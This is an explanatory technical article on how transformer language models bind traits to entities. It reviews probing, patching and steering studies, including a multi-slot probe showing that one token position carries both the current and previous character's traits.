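# Several entities at one token position: what a probe can read and what a language model uses

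## Background: tokens, bindings, probes and interventions

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. Almost all current language models are transformers, which turn each piece of the text into a vector (a long list of numbers) and revise these vectors over many layers before predicting what comes next. When a text describes several people, the vectors have to keep each person's properties separate, or the model will mix the people up. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, try to find where in the vectors these properties are encoded and which of them affect the model's answers.

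A language model may not use a fact even if a researcher can find it in one of the model's vectors. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found that in the models they studied, the vectors for a passage about one person also encode traits of the previous person, and the models use these older traits to answer some questions but not others. This section uses one of their short example texts, "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", to explain tokens, bindings, probes and interventions.

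### Positions and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. If each word and full stop is one token, the example has eight tokens. Rarer words are often split into several tokens. A token position is one place in this sequence. The word "is" occurs at positions 2 and 6, and the model computes a separate vector for each. The tokens at positions 1 to 4 are "Alice's tokens", and those at positions 5 to 8 are "Bob's tokens".

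At each position the model starts from an embedding, a vector that it looks up for the token, and every layer then adds something to it. The running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer "reads" from the stream through one linear map and "writes" its output back through another, which involves only matrix multiplication and addition. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so layers can put different information into different parts of it, and whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues believed that part of this space is often reserved for information about tokens other than the one at that position.

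An activation is the value of one of the model's internal vectors on a given input. Saying that an activation contains "tall" usually means that its dot product with a fixed direction for "tall" is large. Not every concept is represented this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats linear directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and lists several counterexamples.

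### Attention, MLP layers and logits

A transformer layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query at one position, multiplied with the key at another, gives a score for how strongly the head should draw on that other position. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head adds up the values with these weights. If one leaves out a normalisation step, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write what one head adds to the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ as

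$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),$$

where $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ produce queries, keys and values, $W_O$ maps the result back into the residual stream, and $d_h$ is the size of the head. Queries and keys settle where information comes from, and values settle what comes across. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable, so an experimenter can change one and leave the other alone.

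The condition $j \le i$ means that information only travels forward. Bob's tokens can contain information about Alice, but the model computes Alice's tokens without access to Bob's sentence, so they cannot contain anything about Bob.

The other part of the layer is an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). At each position separately, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. An MLP can therefore compare Alice's trait with Bob's only if attention has already brought both traits to the same position, which is one reason to care whether models ever do this.

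After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a number called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the question "Is anyone tall?" follows the example text, the model's answer appears in the logits for "Yes" and "No" at the last position. Researchers can change something inside the model and measure how these logits move. The vectors at earlier positions affect these logits only through attention.

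### Binding

Binding is the link between a trait and the entity (a person or thing in the text) it belongs to. Bogdan and Lindsey compare it to vision, where someone who sees a red square and a blue circle does not mistake them for a blue square and a red circle, although both scenes contain the same colours and shapes.

A model that stored only the set of words in a text could not track who has which attribute. "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and "Alice is cool. Bob is tall." contain the same words, so the model would be in the same state after both texts and would give the same answer to "Who is tall?", which would be wrong for one of them. Better processing later would not help, because the model did not store the pairing.

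When entities are at separate positions, a model has a simple way to bind each one to its attribute. At the word "tall", attention can bring in "Alice" from two positions earlier, so one vector holds both. To answer a later question about the tall person, the model then needs only a query that matches "tall" and a value that carries "Alice". There is also evidence for less direct schemes. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that models attach the same abstract label, a binding ID, to an entity and to its attribute and later match the labels. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, find a mixture of three retrieval mechanisms. On Bogdan and Lindsey's reading of this earlier work, no known scheme involves a model representing two entities at one position.

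### How Bob's tokens can come to describe Alice

Nothing in the architecture confines facts about Alice to Alice's tokens, though. For example, an attention head at the full stop after "cool" may have a query that matches keys in the preceding sentence. If it puts most of its weight on the full stop after "tall", it adds that position's value to the vector at Bob's full stop. If the value carries "tall", that vector now contains both Bob's trait and Alice's.

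Something similar is well established for single tokens. Barez and colleagues recount that Elhage and colleagues found a head that copies each token's information to the next position in a transformer with two layers and no MLPs. After the sequence A B C, the vector at C therefore contains information about B. When B appears again later, a head in the next layer can use that information to attend to C and predict that C comes next, so the model clearly uses the copy of B stored at C.

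With whole descriptions, the direction of the copy matters. If "tall" arrived on Bob's tokens in the same direction it had on Alice's, Bob's vector would contain both "tall" and "cool" with no sign of which trait belongs to whom, the same problem as in a bag of words. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ can prevent this by changing the direction during the copy. "Tall" can then arrive as "the previous person is tall", in a direction of its own, without altering "the current person is cool". Bogdan and Lindsey call the directions for the entity being described the current-entity slot and those for the entity just before it the prior-entity slot.

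### Reading activations and changing them

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while the model stays fixed. They run the model on many texts, save the vector $h$ at a chosen layer and position, and label it with the property of interest, such as Alice's trait. The probe learns a matrix $W$ and a constant $b$ and predicts the trait with the largest entry in $Wh + b$. Each trait therefore has one direction, and the probe measures how far the activation points along it. Researchers judge the probe by its accuracy on held-out texts, compared with chance. To probe for Alice's trait on Bob's tokens, they also need texts that assign the two traits independently, because otherwise the probe could guess Alice's trait from Bob's. They keep the probe linear because, as Barez and colleagues warn, a flexible classifier may itself compute a property from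 other information in the vector. The unembedding matrix provides another linear readout, which needs no training. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes how applying this matrix to a vector from a middle layer ranks the vocabulary by closeness to that vector, although middle layers may arrange information in a way the matrix doesn't fit.

Activation patching replaces activations in one run of the model with those from a run on a different prompt. Suppose the source text is "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and the target text is "Alice is funny. Bob is cool.", both followed by "Is anyone tall?" The researcher runs the model on the target text, swaps in the source run's vectors at chosen positions, lets the run finish and measures how far the logits move from "No" towards "Yes". Swapping the vectors at Alice's tokens tests whether the answer depends on the information there. Bob's sentence is the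 same in both texts, so the vectors at his tokens differ only in information from Alice's sentence, and swapping them tests whether the answer depends on that information. Patching is imprecise because it transfers everything that differs at the chosen positions, including any inference already computed from Alice's trait, such as that she and Bob are opposites.

Steering is more selective than replacing an activation $h$. The researcher adds a chosen vector $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to get $h + \alpha v$. Often, $v$ is the mean activation at the trait word in texts where the previous person was tall, minus the mean in texts where that person was, say, timid. Subtracting the means roughly cancels whatever varies independently of the previous person's trait. Too large an $\alpha$ damages the model's output in general, so a change in the answer is informative only if it goes in the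 direction the hypothesis predicts.

These methods support different claims. Information is decodable from an activation (equivalently, linearly available) if a linear probe can read it on held-out data. The model uses the information if changing it inside the model changes a specified output in the predicted way. High probe accuracy establishes only decodability, since an activation can contain information that no later computation uses. Barez and colleagues include both conditions in their definition of a feature, which must both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it.

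The "stated output" matters in the definition because a claim that a model uses Alice's height on Bob's tokens is incomplete without saying what the model uses it for. The model might need the information on Bob's tokens to answer who came before Bob, but not to answer whether anyone is tall, because it can get Alice's height directly from her own tokens. An experiment on one of these questions doesn't settle the other.

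### A toy model with four directions

A residual stream with only four coordinates is enough to illustrate all of this. Suppose the coordinates are at right angles to each other, and consider the vectors at the two full stops.

| Position | current-tall | current-cool | prior-tall | prior-cool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's full stop | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob's full stop | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Bob's vector starts as (0,1,0,0), from his own sentence. An attention head then puts all its attention weight on the full stop of Alice's sentence. The head's matrices turn current-tall into prior-tall and current-cool into prior-cool, so it adds (0,0,1,0) to Bob's vector. The sum is (0,1,1,0).

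A probe on Bob's token can always tell correctly whether Alice is tall by reading the third coordinate, that is, by using the weights (0,0,1,0). Here it returns 1. If Alice had been described as cool instead of tall, Bob's vector would have been (0,1,0,1) and the probe would have returned 0.

Now suppose that the part of the model that computes the answer to "Is anyone tall?" is a downstream reader with weights (1,0,0,0). Applied to Bob's token, it gives 0 and misses the information that the probe finds there. Applied to Alice's token, it gives 1, so the model correctly outputs "yes". We cannot tell from the model's behaviour that the copy on Bob's token had no effect on the answer.

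Patching shows which token's vector the answer depends on. If we replace the vector at Bob's token with the one at Bob's token in "Alice is cool. Bob is cool.", it becomes (0,1,0,1), the reader still finds its 1 at Alice's token, and the answer stays yes. If we instead replace the vector at Alice's token, after the copying, it becomes (0,1,0,0), the reader no longer finds its 1 at any token, and the answer changes to no. Bob's vector is still (0,1,1,0) in this second case, so a probe on it indicates that Alice is tall even though the model answers that no one is.

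A second reader, for the question "Is the person before Bob tall?", applies the weights (0,0,1,0) at Bob's token. The swap at Bob's token changes this reader's output from 1 to 0. The third number in Bob's vector is therefore used for this question but not for "Is anyone tall?"

The toy example is idealized in at least one way. Large models probably encode more features than they have dimensions, in which case the feature directions can only be nearly orthogonal. If the copy of "tall" on Bob's token also had 0.1 in the first coordinate, the reader with weights (1,0,0,0) would pick up a faint signal of 0.1 instead of nothing. But it is realistic for a reader to take in only a few directions. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that the models write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, and later layers read them from there.

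The coordinates and readers are built into the toy, but nobody knows them in advance in a trained model. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether one position holds several entities and whether the model uses what that position holds.

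## How models link traits to entities across different positions

When a text describes Alice and then Bob, a language model can keep them apart by putting a different mark on the tokens of each description. The model can then answer a question about Bob by using attention to find a token with Bob's mark and copy the trait from it. Six studies from 2023 to 2026 support versions of this scheme, in which each position carries the mark of a single entity. When the scheme works, the model can answer without the copy of Alice's trait that Bogdan and Lindsey found on Bob's tokens.

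Most of these studies use the term "attribute", which covers traits as well as facts such as where someone lives or what a box contains.

### Binding ID vectors

The experiments in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* use texts such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France", followed by the same sentence about Bob and Thailand. A question then asks which city one of them lives in. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives each pair an index $k$, with 0 for Alice and France and 1 for Bob and Thailand, and adds a vector for this index to the vectors for the words:

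$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

Here $f_E(e)$ encodes the name, $f_A(a)$ encodes the country, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ encode the index $k$. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose index matches his.

Their first test replaced whole vectors. They ran LLaMA-30b on a second text with other names and countries, then copied the vectors at its first country, from all layers, over those at "France" in the original text. They kept every other vector at its original value, so the replacement could affect the answer only through what the model read from that position. When asked about Alice, the model now favoured the capital of the new country, and it still answered "Bangkok" for Bob. When they replaced both the name and the country of the first pair, the model answered correctly about the new name and had almost no preference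 between cities when asked about Alice. The information the model needs for this question therefore lies at the position of each country and each name, although for names some of it also lies on the next token.

A second experiment tested whether the model matches names to countries by their positions in the text. These models apply position information inside attention at every layer, so an experimenter can change a vector's apparent position without changing the vector itself. Swapping the apparent positions of the two names had almost no effect. Swapping the countries' apparent positions had a small effect, which fits a general preference for later countries, regardless of which name they belong to.

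To test the additive form, Feng and Steinhardt needed the index vectors, but they could estimate only the differences between them. They averaged the vectors at the second country over 500 texts and subtracted the average at the first. The identities of the countries roughly cancel, which leaves $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$. Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should swap the two indices, so that the model pairs Alice with Bangkok. Accuracy, measured against the original text, fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the indices of the names had the same effect. When they swapped both, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. This recovery is the paper's best evidence, because two interventions that merely damaged the model would not cancel out. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

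Index vectors from one task can work in another. In texts with three people, the researchers replaced the indices with ones from other tasks. The task's own indices gave 88% accuracy, and chance was 33%. Indices from a task that lists all the names before any of the countries gave 87%, and indices from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%.

The paper also reports an exception to the binding ID scheme. In a multiple-choice task, Tulu-13b processed options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before the question. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the vectors at the end of each option with those from a text in which the letters were swapped. The model's answers almost completely reversed, although the scheme predicts no change, because the tokens at those positions and their indices were the same in both texts. The vectors at the end of "Negative" must therefore have encoded its letter too. The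 researchers call this direct binding, in which one position holds both halves of a pair, but only one pair.

### Order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) concluded in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that the index is based on the order in which a text mentions things. Their texts put seven objects in seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and so on) and ended with a phrase such as "Box Z contains the". They collected the vectors at the box's letter in this last phrase and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one direction ordered the boxes from first-mentioned to last-mentioned.

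Dai and colleagues then moved the vector at "Z" along this direction in steps of fixed size. In one text, one step changed the answer from the coffee to the stone, which was in the second box, and two steps changed it to the map in the third. Three steps still gave the map, and four gave the string in the fifth box, skipping the fourth. They explain that each place in the order covers a range along the direction, so a fixed step may stay within one range or jump over another. On average, though, three steps did favour the object in the fourth box most.

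Order and token position normally increase together. To separate them, the researchers put filler phrases of different lengths in front of the text, which shifted every token without changing the order. The coordinate along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with filler length. It also tracked order in texts that mentioned objects and boxes without putting any object in any box. The direction therefore mainly encodes order and carries little information about whether a relation holds. Order is still enough to find the right object when the text lists the boxes and their contents in the same order.

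Dai and colleagues changed vectors only in the question, whereas Feng and Steinhardt changed them in the description. The experiments therefore test different sides of the match between question and description, and neither set shows how the model computes the index.

### Three ways to find the same item

Order works well as an index for two or three entities, but *Mixing Mechanisms* shows that it becomes unreliable in longer lists. Suppose a model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and is asked what Tim loves. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger distinguish three kinds of information the model could use at the last token to retrieve the answer. In the positional mechanism, it holds the group's position, here fourth. In the lexical mechanism, it holds "Tim" and retrieves the item bound to him. In the reflexive mechanism, it already holds a pointer to the token "tea"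 and follows it.

All three mechanisms lead to tea, so the model's ordinary answers cannot distinguish them. The researchers ran the model on a second text, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and asked what Ann loves. They moved the vector at the last token of this run into the first run, at a layer just before retrieval. Each mechanism would then produce a different answer.

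| What the moved vector carries | Answer it gives in the first text |
|---|---|
| The number of the group (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| Nothing the model uses | tea |

With 20 groups, the positional answer dominated when the vector pointed to the first or last group. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many others came from neighbouring groups. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms made up for this. The shift grew gradually as the researchers lengthened the list from 3 groups to 20. The number of a middle group also became harder to read from the activations with linear probes as the list grew.

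The answer's position within its group determines which of the other two mechanisms the model uses. The vector at "Tim" cannot contain the "tea" that follows it, so for the question "Who loves tea?" the model cannot find the answer by matching "tea" to a name's vector and needs the pointer instead. To check that the vector they were studying held a pointer and not the answer itself, the researchers replaced it with one from a text whose answer was "cod", a word absent from the first text. The model did not answer "cod". When they made the same replacement one layer later, after retrieval, the model answered "cod".

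They also fitted a simple formula to the results. If the moved vector's three signals point to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, the score of group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

The first term is a bell curve around the positional group, with a width that depends on the place in the list. The other two each raise the score of exactly one group. The researchers measured the similarity between the formula's probabilities and those of Gemma-2-2b on a scale from 0 to 1. The full formula scored 0.95. Position alone, with all its weight on one group, scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. Leaving out the lexical term lowered the score only slightly when the answer came first in its group (to 0.94), but much more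 when it came last (to 0.75). Leaving out the reflexive term lowered the score to 0.69 when the answer came first and to 0.92 when it came last.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over 150 interventions for each combination of groups, so it describes typical behaviour rather than single answers. Their interventions deliberately made the three signals point to different groups. When two signals pointed to the same group, the model consistently chose that group.

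### A grid of entities and relations

In the texts so far, each entity has one attribute, or the question specifies which one matters. A person in a longer text may have a birthplace, a home and a job, so an index for the person is not enough to pick out one of them. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, propose that models use two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation, which together define a cell. If the text says that Sean hails from Phoenix and lives in Perm, and that Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, then "Berlin" has entity index 2 and relation index 2.

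They took the vectors at the attribute words from layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and fitted a Partial Least Squares regression. Unlike principal component analysis, this method uses the labels to find the few directions in which the vectors vary most closely with the two indices. Two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. Plotted along the first two, the attributes formed a grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other.

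A good fit shows only that the indices can be decoded, so the researchers also changed the vectors. They used questions that give an example instead of naming the relation, such as "Sean goes with Perm, so what goes with Jose?" The model must take the relation index from "Perm" and the entity index from "Jose", and find the attribute in that cell. When the researchers moved the vector at an attribute word across the plane of the grid, that word's logit was highest inside its own cell and lower further away. Shifting the relation index at the example word by one lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of the attribute in the neighbouring cell.

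As a control, Dai and colleagues perturbed the attribute vectors within the grid's subspace, which sharply reduced accuracy, and within a random subspace, which barely changed it. This control is weaker evidence than the shifts from one cell to the next, which show that the direction encodes an index by producing the predicted neighbour. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions has little to do with anything the model computes, so perturbing almost any meaningful direction would reduce accuracy more, whether or not it encoded an index.

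The grid encodes more than word order. When the researchers shuffled the order of the attributes for the second and third person, the relation indices still followed the order in which the text introduced the relations for the first person. However, the subspace changes with the topic. A fit from one topic often predicted the indices poorly on another until the researchers added a translation vector between the two. They computed this vector separately for each cell, so some of the improvement follows from the method itself.

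### When the text changes what is true

A binding can also go out of date. If a text describes an apple being put in Box 1 and later removed, the model could update its representation of the boxes immediately, or keep the information from each sentence separate and combine it when asked about the boxes.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found evidence for the second option. Their texts described seven boxes, then put in, removed or moved objects, and ended with a phrase that queried one box, such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained two kinds of linear probe on CodeLlama-13B's vector at the last token. The first predicted which box an object was in, and its accuracy stayed below 30% for objects that the text mentioned. The second predicted only whether the object was in the queried box, and its accuracy reached nearly 90%, against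 a chance level of about 50%. The first kind still beat its chance level of about 12%, but this does not necessarily mean that the vector describes the other boxes. If the texts spread objects evenly, a probe could score more than 25% by recognising only the objects in the queried box and guessing the rest.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel at the last token, rather than working through the changes to the box one layer at a time. If it worked layer by layer, a probe should find the box's older states in earlier layers and its final state in later ones, but they saw no such sequence.

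The model's method depends on the kind of change. For "Put the watch into Box 1", it mostly uses the same mechanism as for the original description. Attention heads pass the object's place in the order to the last token, through the same subspace in both cases, and later heads use that place to find the object.

Tang and colleagues trained probes to read whether an object was in a box, had never been there or had left it. The probes could read a mark of removal at both the object's token and the box's token. When the researchers erased the directions that the probes used at the object's token in early layers, the removed object reappeared in the model's answer. Erasing them at the box's token did not have this effect. The model therefore used only the mark at the object's token for this answer.

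The mark the model used is attached to the object, not to the pair of object and box. This predicts that a model will treat an object as removed even when the text names the wrong box. For example, if the hat is in Box 3 and the text says "Remove the hat from Box 0", the hat should stay in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B nevertheless left the object out of its box in 84% of such cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Erasing the mark in the best single layer restored the object in 66% and 59% of these failures, respectively. The mark does not always determine the answer, because when a text removed an object and then put it into another box, Llama-3.1-70B made errors in only 1% of cases, compared with 62% for CodeLlama-13B.

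Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, traced how a model handles a swap between two boxes. For example, boxes R, S and T contain a rabbit, a sock and a toy, the text swaps the contents of R and S, and the question asks what is in R. Oh and Demberg favour the explanation that the sock keeps its old index of 1, and the model changes R's index from 0 to 1 only when it needs to answer. In a full update, the model would instead attach "sock" to R as soon as it read about the swap.

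Activation patching supported the alternative. Patching the full stop after the swap sentence affected only the answer about the box in question, while patching the last position had a stronger effect and worked for all three boxes. Information about the sock reached the answer directly from the original word "sock". In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy, while random sets of 38 heads reached 34%.

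Oh and Demberg then studied the heads that determine where the model retrieves from. Shifting the index in either these heads' queries or their keys moved their attention towards the other pair. Shifting it in both returned attention almost to where it started, as expected if the heads match the index in a query with the index in a key. The answer's logits did not return as closely, and still moved somewhat more than with a random direction. Changing the keys at the objects moved both attention and the logits, but changing only the keys at the box letters redirected attention and left the logits nearly unchanged.

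### Where the accounts agree and conflict

All of these studies distinguish an attribute's content from the information the model uses to find it. Changing that information makes the model retrieve a different attribute from the text, while the attribute's content stays where it was. The studies of changing texts also report that much of the processing happens only after the model has received the question. Oh and Demberg cite Tang and colleagues' result as consistent with their own.

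Some of these findings only appear to conflict. Feng and Steinhardt found that binding does not depend on a token's position, while the later studies use "positional mechanism" to refer to a place in the order. A single row of indices is also compatible with a grid, because a text with one relation cannot reveal a relation index. Feng and Steinhardt's index vectors transferred between tasks better than one might expect if the grid moves with the topic. But Feng and Steinhardt transferred only the differences between indices, which a shift shared by all the indices does not change.

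Other disagreements are real. An index based on order alone cannot explain retrieval from the middle of a long list, where models rely on names and direct pointers instead. The removal mark is not tied to a pair, so models do not handle every fact about an entity through binding. The heads also work differently across models. In the two Llama models that Oh and Demberg tested, shifting the queries had little effect, and the effects of shifting queries and keys together did not cancel out. Those models seem to hold binding information mainly in the keys.

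### Two bindings at one position

These experiments show that one position can hold several words' worth of information, but none tests whether it can hold the bindings of two entities. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, earlier work found that the last word of a group gathers information about the whole group. Direct binding puts a letter and its option at the same position. In both cases, everything at the position belongs to one group or pair.

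The additive form would not work for two. Suppose that a model simply added Alice's trait and index to Bob's at the same position. The result would be the same for both ways of pairing them:

$$[f_A(\text{tall}) + b_A(0)] + [f_A(\text{cool}) + b_A(1)] = [f_A(\text{cool}) + b_A(0)] + [f_A(\text{tall}) + b_A(1)].$$

The vector would contain both traits and both indices, but not which entity is tall. The order direction and the grid have a similar limit, because a vector has only one coordinate along the order direction and only one point on the grid's plane. The current-entity and prior-entity slots would avoid this problem by using separate directions for each entity.

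The replacement experiments give limited evidence about what the model uses. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the vector at the second country with one from a text that had a different first country. If the new vector held a copy of that first country, and the model used the copy to answer questions about Alice, the first person, its answers about her should have changed, but they did not. Such a copy may still exist, and the model may use it for other questions. Tang and colleagues' probes do not settle this either, because the probes that told the boxes apart did so by number, and information such as "the previous box held a watch" is not tied to a fixed number. To look for a second entity directly, researchers have to train a probe to predict Alice's trait from the vectors at Bob's tokens.

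## Probing evidence that one position holds two entities

Bogdan and Lindsey gave a model lists of characters and trained a probe on the vectors at the full stops. From a vector in one character's description, the probe could read both that character's trait and the previous character's. This is good evidence that a single vector can hold traits of two entities. The evidence that the two traits lie in nearly perpendicular directions is weaker, because it comes from the probe's weights and not from the activations.

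### The character lists

The study used 10,000 prompts. In each prompt, a user presents eight characters for a story. Each character has one of 15 traits: athletic, analytical, creative, organized, social, patient, brave, honest, curious, nurturing, practical, ambitious, independent, articulate or calm. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote descriptions that imply the trait, so a probe has to pick up more than a single word such as "calm". For example, George, who is presumably calm, watches raindrops run down windows and keeps smooth stones in his pockets.

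Every description has four sentences, and a fixed closing line follows it. Bogdan and Lindsey ran the prompts through Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 64 layers, and saved the layer 45 residual stream at each description's four full stops. This gave them 32 vectors per prompt.

### How the multi-slot probe works

An ordinary linear probe makes one prediction per vector, but at Bob's full stop the researchers want two, one for Alice and one for Bob. Their multi-slot probe has $K$ linear classifiers, called slots, which all the characters share. Each place in the list has its own router, which sets how much each slot contributes to the prediction for the character in that place.

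Let $h_t$ be the vector at full stop $t$. Classifier $k$ multiplies it by a weight matrix $W_k$ and returns 15 logits, one for each trait:

$$z_{k,t} = W_k^{\top} h_t .$$

The router for character $e$ multiplies the same vector by its own matrix $R_e$, and a softmax turns the result into $K$ positive weights that sum to one:

$$\alpha_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(R_e^{\top} h_t\right).$$

The probe adds up the classifiers' logits with these weights, and another softmax gives the probability of each trait for character $e$:

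$$p_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, z_{k,t}\right).$$

For example, suppose a probe with two slots reads the vector (0,1,1,0) at Bob's full stop in the toy model and chooses between only two traits, tall and cool. The first classifier reads the two current-entity coordinates with a weight of 5 and returns the logits (0,5). The second reads the two prior-entity coordinates with the same weight and returns (5,0). If Alice's router gives the classifiers weights of 0.1 and 0.9, her combined logits are 0.1 × (0,5) + 0.9 × (5,0) = (4.5, 0.5), which makes "tall" 98% probable. Bob's router gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so his most probable trait is "cool".

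The routers need a sign that this full stop belongs to the second character, and the toy vector has none. In the real lists, the activations must therefore also encode roughly how far along the list each token is. This fits the order direction that Dai and colleagues found.

Bogdan and Lindsey trained all the classifiers and routers together to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which adds up the negative log probability of the correct trait $y_e$ over all valid pairs of character and full stop:

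$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{e}\sum_{t \ge t_e} -\log p_{e,t}(y_e).$$

Here $t_e$ is the first full stop in the description of character $e$. In the example, Alice's correct prediction adds only about 0.02 to the loss, whereas her prediction would add about 4 if her router had the opposite weights. Training therefore pushes each router towards whichever classifier works for its character, without anyone assigning roles to the classifiers in advance.

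The probe makes one prediction at each of the first character's four full stops, two at each of the second character's, and so on up to eight, so each prompt gives 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 144 labelled pairs. The condition in the loss must be $t \ge t_e$ to give the stated 144 pairs. The paper prints it as $t > t_e$, which would leave out the first full stop of every description and give only 136.

The researchers trained the probe on 80% of the prompts and tested it on the other 20%, keeping all the vectors from a prompt in the same set. If they had split the data by vector, they might have trained the probe on three of George's full stops and tested it on the fourth.

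### Which traits the probe can read

At a character's own full stops, the probe predicted that character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait with high accuracy. Accuracy dropped for characters further back, except for the first character in the list, whose trait the probe could still predict far into the text.

With four slots, two of the classifiers had clear roles. At each character's full stops, the routers selected one classifier for that character (the current-entity slot) and another for the character just before it (the prior-entity slot). The other two classifiers handled earlier characters, with no clear division between them.

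These roles are relative, so the classifier that reads the second character's trait on the third's full stops also reads the seventh character's trait on the eighth's. The binding schemes in the earlier studies use a fixed index, so the second person in a text stays the second. Here, the same trait moves from one set of directions to another when the text goes on to the next character. The two schemes are compatible, since the routers can work only if the activations hold some information about the place in the list.

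However, the probe's routers correspond to places in the list, so the probe never has to read a name. A success shows that the vector at Bob's full stop carries the previous character's trait, but not that it links this trait to the name "Alice".

### Accuracy by number of slots

Bogdan and Lindsey repeated the training with one to seven slots. They also repeated it on Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model from the same family as Qwen3-32B, and on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is from a different family. The table gives the average accuracy over all pairs of a character and a full stop in the test prompts.

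| Number of slots | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 28.7% | 29.7% |
| 2 | 47.0% | 44.1% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 54.2% | 49.7% | 51.0% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 50.3% | 51.0% |
| 5 | 57.9% | 50.2% | 50.8% |
| 6 | 57.6% | 49.6% | 53.8% |
| 7 | 58.2% | 51.0% | 51.3% |

An average of 47% looks low for a probe that supposedly reads two characters well. Most of the 144 pairs, however, concern characters further back. A calculation that Bogdan and Lindsey do not make shows what to expect. Of the 144 pairs, 32 concern the current character, 28 the previous one and 84 an older one. Assume that the 15 traits are equally common and independent of each other, so that chance is 1/15. If a probe reads the current character perfectly and is at chance on everyone else, its expected accuracy is

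$$\frac{32 + 112/15}{144} \approx 27\%.$$

If it also reads the previous character perfectly, the expected accuracy is

$$\frac{60 + 84/15}{144} \approx 46\%.$$

The observed values for Qwen3-32B are 29.7% with one slot and 47.0% with two, slightly above these figures. The match alone does not show which characters the probe reads, since other mixtures of hits and misses could give the same averages. But it is consistent with the separate accuracies and the router results.

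The one-slot figure is limited evidence about the model. With a single slot, the routers have only one option, so the probe gives the same answer for every character at a given full stop. It cannot be right about both Alice and Bob unless they share a trait, even if the vector fully encodes both traits. It can score slightly above 27% by favouring traits that occur more than once in the list so far.

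That figure also implies that traits repeat within prompts, as they would if the researchers drew each one at random. If no two characters in a prompt shared a trait, a one-slot probe could be right on at most 32 of the 144 pairs (22%), and all three models exceed this. Without repeats, a probe could use Bob's trait to narrow down Alice's by elimination, although this would only raise chance accuracy from 1/15 to 1/14.

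Adding a second slot raised accuracy by 17 points in Qwen3-32B and by 15 to 17 points in the other two models. This gain is informative because a second slot would have added very little if Alice's trait were on Bob's full stop in the same directions as his own.

The third slot added 7 points in Qwen3-32B, which Bogdan and Lindsey attribute mainly to the first character. The four-slot probe's overall accuracy of 56.3% roughly indicates how much the model retains about older characters. Even if the probe were perfect on the current and previous characters, it would need about 25% accuracy on the older ones to reach that figure. If it were at chance on all older characters except the first, it would need about 71% accuracy on the first.

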